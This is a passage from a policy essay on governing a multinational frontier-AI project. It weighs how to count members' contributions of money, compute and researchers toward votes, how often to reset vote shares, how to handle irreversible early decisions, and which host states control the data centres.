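In the example everyone knows what each member contributes, but real members would argue about it, because the choice of measure can decide who has a veto. Forethought's draft treaty lets members contribute money or "in-kind services or products" without putting a price on the latter. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of mid-sized countries ("bridge powers") that would build frontier AI without the United States or China. Members could provide funding, computing power, data or talent "in calibrated amounts". Whoever calibrates those amounts would have a lot of power, as the disputes over the IMF's quota formula suggest.

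Money is the easiest contribution to audit. But A could pay 60 percent of the budget and get most of it back through contracts, rents and electricity bills paid to its own companies. Members could also relabel research grants they were going to give anyway as contributions, or a rich outsider could pay D's contribution in return for D's vote. Counting contributions net of contracts would address the first problem, though it would penalize members whose companies made the best bids.

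Computing power is closer to what the project needs, but it is unclear whose contribution it is. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. Suppose half of B's 40 percent in year five comes from data centres on its territory that belong to A's companies. If the treaty counts computing power by location, A has 30 percent and B has 40, so B has the veto. If it counts by owner, A has 50 percent and B has 20, so A has the veto. A third state that rents the machines could also claim them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks only ownership and notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use.

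Members could also hand over ageing chips and claim credit for the original price. The project could prevent this by crediting members only for the computing time it receives, at the current rental price.

Chips are hard to count because not all of their locations are known. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Trade records don't help much. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports. A project can inspect the chips a member delivers, so overstating a contribution would be fairly hard. A member could more easily keep chips back and train its own models with them, which matters if the treaty forbids that.

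A chip count also gives countries no votes for their role in producing chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Buyers would get the votes, and the supplier would have to rely on its power to stop selling for influence.

Researchers are even harder to assign to a country. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as having ties to countries other than the United States and China. The figure includes anyone who comes from such a country or works in one, so a French researcher in California qualifies. This suits their purpose of showing whom these countries might "call home", but if votes were based on it, France and the United States could both claim the same person. Members could also second large numbers of mediocre staff to gain votes, and if votes depended on citations,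 members would have a reason to manipulate the counts.

Basing votes on use worked well at Intelsat, where members paid for every circuit. In an AI project, members could inflate their use by having automated programs send pointless queries, so each query would have to cost enough to deter this. Even then, use would reflect only part of the project's costs. Abecassis and colleagues point out that the cost of running a model grows with the number of users in each country, while the cost of training it does not. Votes based on use would also favour members that deploy AI quickly. If a government restricted a risky model at home, it would lose votes, and members that had not restricted it would gain more say over the project's safety decisions.

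The least bad measure is probably the money and computing time the project has received, both checked by an outside auditor. Members could pay researchers from the budget and not count them toward votes. Under any measure, though, a member with 33 percent, near the threshold, has much more reason to inflate its contribution than one with 20 percent.

### Five-year reviews and the pace of AI

The IMF and the World Bank review their members' shares every five years, and AI changes a great deal in that time. Epoch AI counts 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026 on its capabilities index, which combines over 50 benchmarks. The median leader led for about seven weeks. At the same rate, the lead would change about 36 times between one review and the next.

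These are changes between companies' models, not between states. Some are between models from the same company, as when OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini. The count also includes improvements so small that they could be noise. In a separate analysis with data to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every leading model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models were seven months behind on average. The gap was similar in mid-2026, when the best Chinese model on the index, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May, scored about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November. A project that gave states votes according to which had the best model would therefore not have had to change the votes.

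States' shares of computing power have been fairly stable too. The United States had about three quarters of the capacity in known AI computing clusters in May 2025, according to Epoch AI, and China had 15 percent. A later estimate, based on customs records and covering chips since 2022, puts the United States at 72 percent and China at about 10. But the ranking has changed a lot over a longer period. Germany, Japan and France used to be among the leaders in supercomputing and are now marginal in AI clusters.

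The shares of smaller members may move faster. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that European AI capacity will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031. Most of Europe's capacity is now in the Nordic countries, but by 2031 France would have 37 percent and Norway and Germany 9 percent each. The forecast makes the optimistic assumption that companies and governments will build most of what they have announced. If the forecast is even roughly right, a European project that permanently based votes on today's computing power would badly underrepresent France within five years.

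Shares can also stay stable while the amount each member has to pay grows enormously. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Five years of growth at that rate would multiply it by almost 100. If a project grew that fast, a member that started with 60 percent and doubled its contribution every year would have a share of only about 20 percent after five years.

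Costs are rising at a similar speed. Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, though they warn that the figures are unreliable. A project that paid for one such run each year from 2025 to 2028 would spend 60 percent of its total in the last year. Even if votes were based on each member's total payments since the founding, vote shares would therefore change quickly, and early payments would not protect a founder's share for long.

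Capabilities will probably have changed as much as budgets by the time of a review. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Five years at that rate would add 70 points, almost three times the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Members might be voting on systems that nobody had in mind when they agreed on the shares.

A yearly reset looks much more suitable, provided it is automatic. If an AI project had to negotiate and ratify every change, as the IMF does, its shares would soon be badly out of date. With very frequent resets, a member near a third of the votes could gain and lose its veto every few months. Averaging contributions over the last two or three years would smooth this out, and because contributions grow so fast, the latest year would still count for most of the average.

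### When later votes come too late

It made sense for the Europeans to accept early American control of Intelsat in return for more votes later. Satellites wear out, so there would be new ones to design and new contracts to award after 1973.

Suppose the members in the example decide in year two what goals to build into their most capable system. B has 25 percent of the votes and cannot block the decision without a partner. B gains its own veto in year four. If the system has by then designed its successors or given A a large military advantage, B can veto only the decisions that remain, and a promise of votes in year five is valuable only if important choices are still open then.

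B should therefore bargain in the opposite way from the Europeans in 1964. It could accept a smaller share of routine votes later in return for a say in the few early decisions that members cannot undo. Requiring three of the four members to agree to those decisions would help B more than having its own veto in year four, even if A kept 60 percent of the votes on everything else.

So far, early leads in AI have done little to decide which company stays ahead. GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch's index for 352 days, and no later model has led for even 100. On this evidence, B might be right to wait. But nobody has yet built the kind of system that worries supporters of a shared project, so we cannot tell from this record whether a lead in it would be as brief. Forethought's 2025 report on Intelsat leaves open whether members could still enforce their agreements once one of them had a decisive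 advantage.

### Who controls the machines

Voting also works only if the losing side obeys. If A hosts all the data centres, it can ignore a decision it dislikes, lock out the other members' engineers and carry on alone. B could object, but its 40 percent would not let it stop A.

Forethought's plan to put only half of the computing power in the United States reduces this danger, but the size of the reduction depends on when A breaks the agreement. If A seized its half before training had finished, it would have the capacity that the whole project had about nine months earlier, at current growth rates, which would be a setback for A but hardly a disaster. If it acted after training, it would need only a copy of the weights and enough machines to run them. Spreading out the data centres would then give the others little protection, so they would still need the divided keys and kill switches.

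Growth makes it easier to correct a bad distribution. Suppose member A hosts 60 percent of the project's capacity. If total capacity grows 2.5 times in a year and the members put all the new machines elsewhere, A's share falls to 24 percent without moving any existing machines. The members could use this method to match each member's share of hosting to its share of votes. A would object if it had the cheapest electricity, and the others would have to find sites and power very quickly. The United States has more than ten times as many data centres as any other country, according to Stanford HAI.

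There is also pressure to concentrate computing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Abecassis and colleagues want a partnership with a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states, because researchers need a critical mass of colleagues and concentrated computing still performs somewhat better. They would supplement these with machines elsewhere, and cite a French-British collaboration in which computing centres contribute to shared training while keeping control of their own data. This is a sensible compromise, but members without a core facility would have to trust those that host one, and no voting rule can remove the need for that trust.

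Abecassis and colleagues warn that a foreign provider with physical access to the hardware could tamper with models or cut off access in a crisis, and they want the partnership to use as little foreign computing power as possible. The same warning applies to hosts inside the partnership, although members that share ownership and depend on each other have more to lose from cheating. Abecassis and colleagues add that better hardware security could one day make physical access much harder to exploit.

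An AI project that left out the United States would avoid having one dominant host, but it would still depend on the United States. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that their plan assumes continued access to advanced chips, many of them sold by American companies. Even with no vote in the project, the United States could hold it up by refusing export licences.

Sharing the use of a finished model is easier than sharing its training. Taylor and Tan (2025) describe how several organisations pooled computing power to offer Apertus, an open Swiss language model, to users around the world. Machines in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore or Australia may answer a query, so no single host can shut the service down. In *AI Multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan propose that a small coalition of middle powers co-own computing power, data and models, starting with pilots in areas such as green energy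 trade and biosecurity monitoring.

Apertus shows that shared access works technically, but its weights are public, so nobody had to decide who could be trusted with them. For a secret model, Abecassis and colleagues suggest that access could grow with each member's contribution. D might get a tenth of the computing time, for example. As long as A runs the servers, it can cut off D's access. Giving D its own copy of the weights would prevent this, but then no vote by the other members could stop D from misusing the model.
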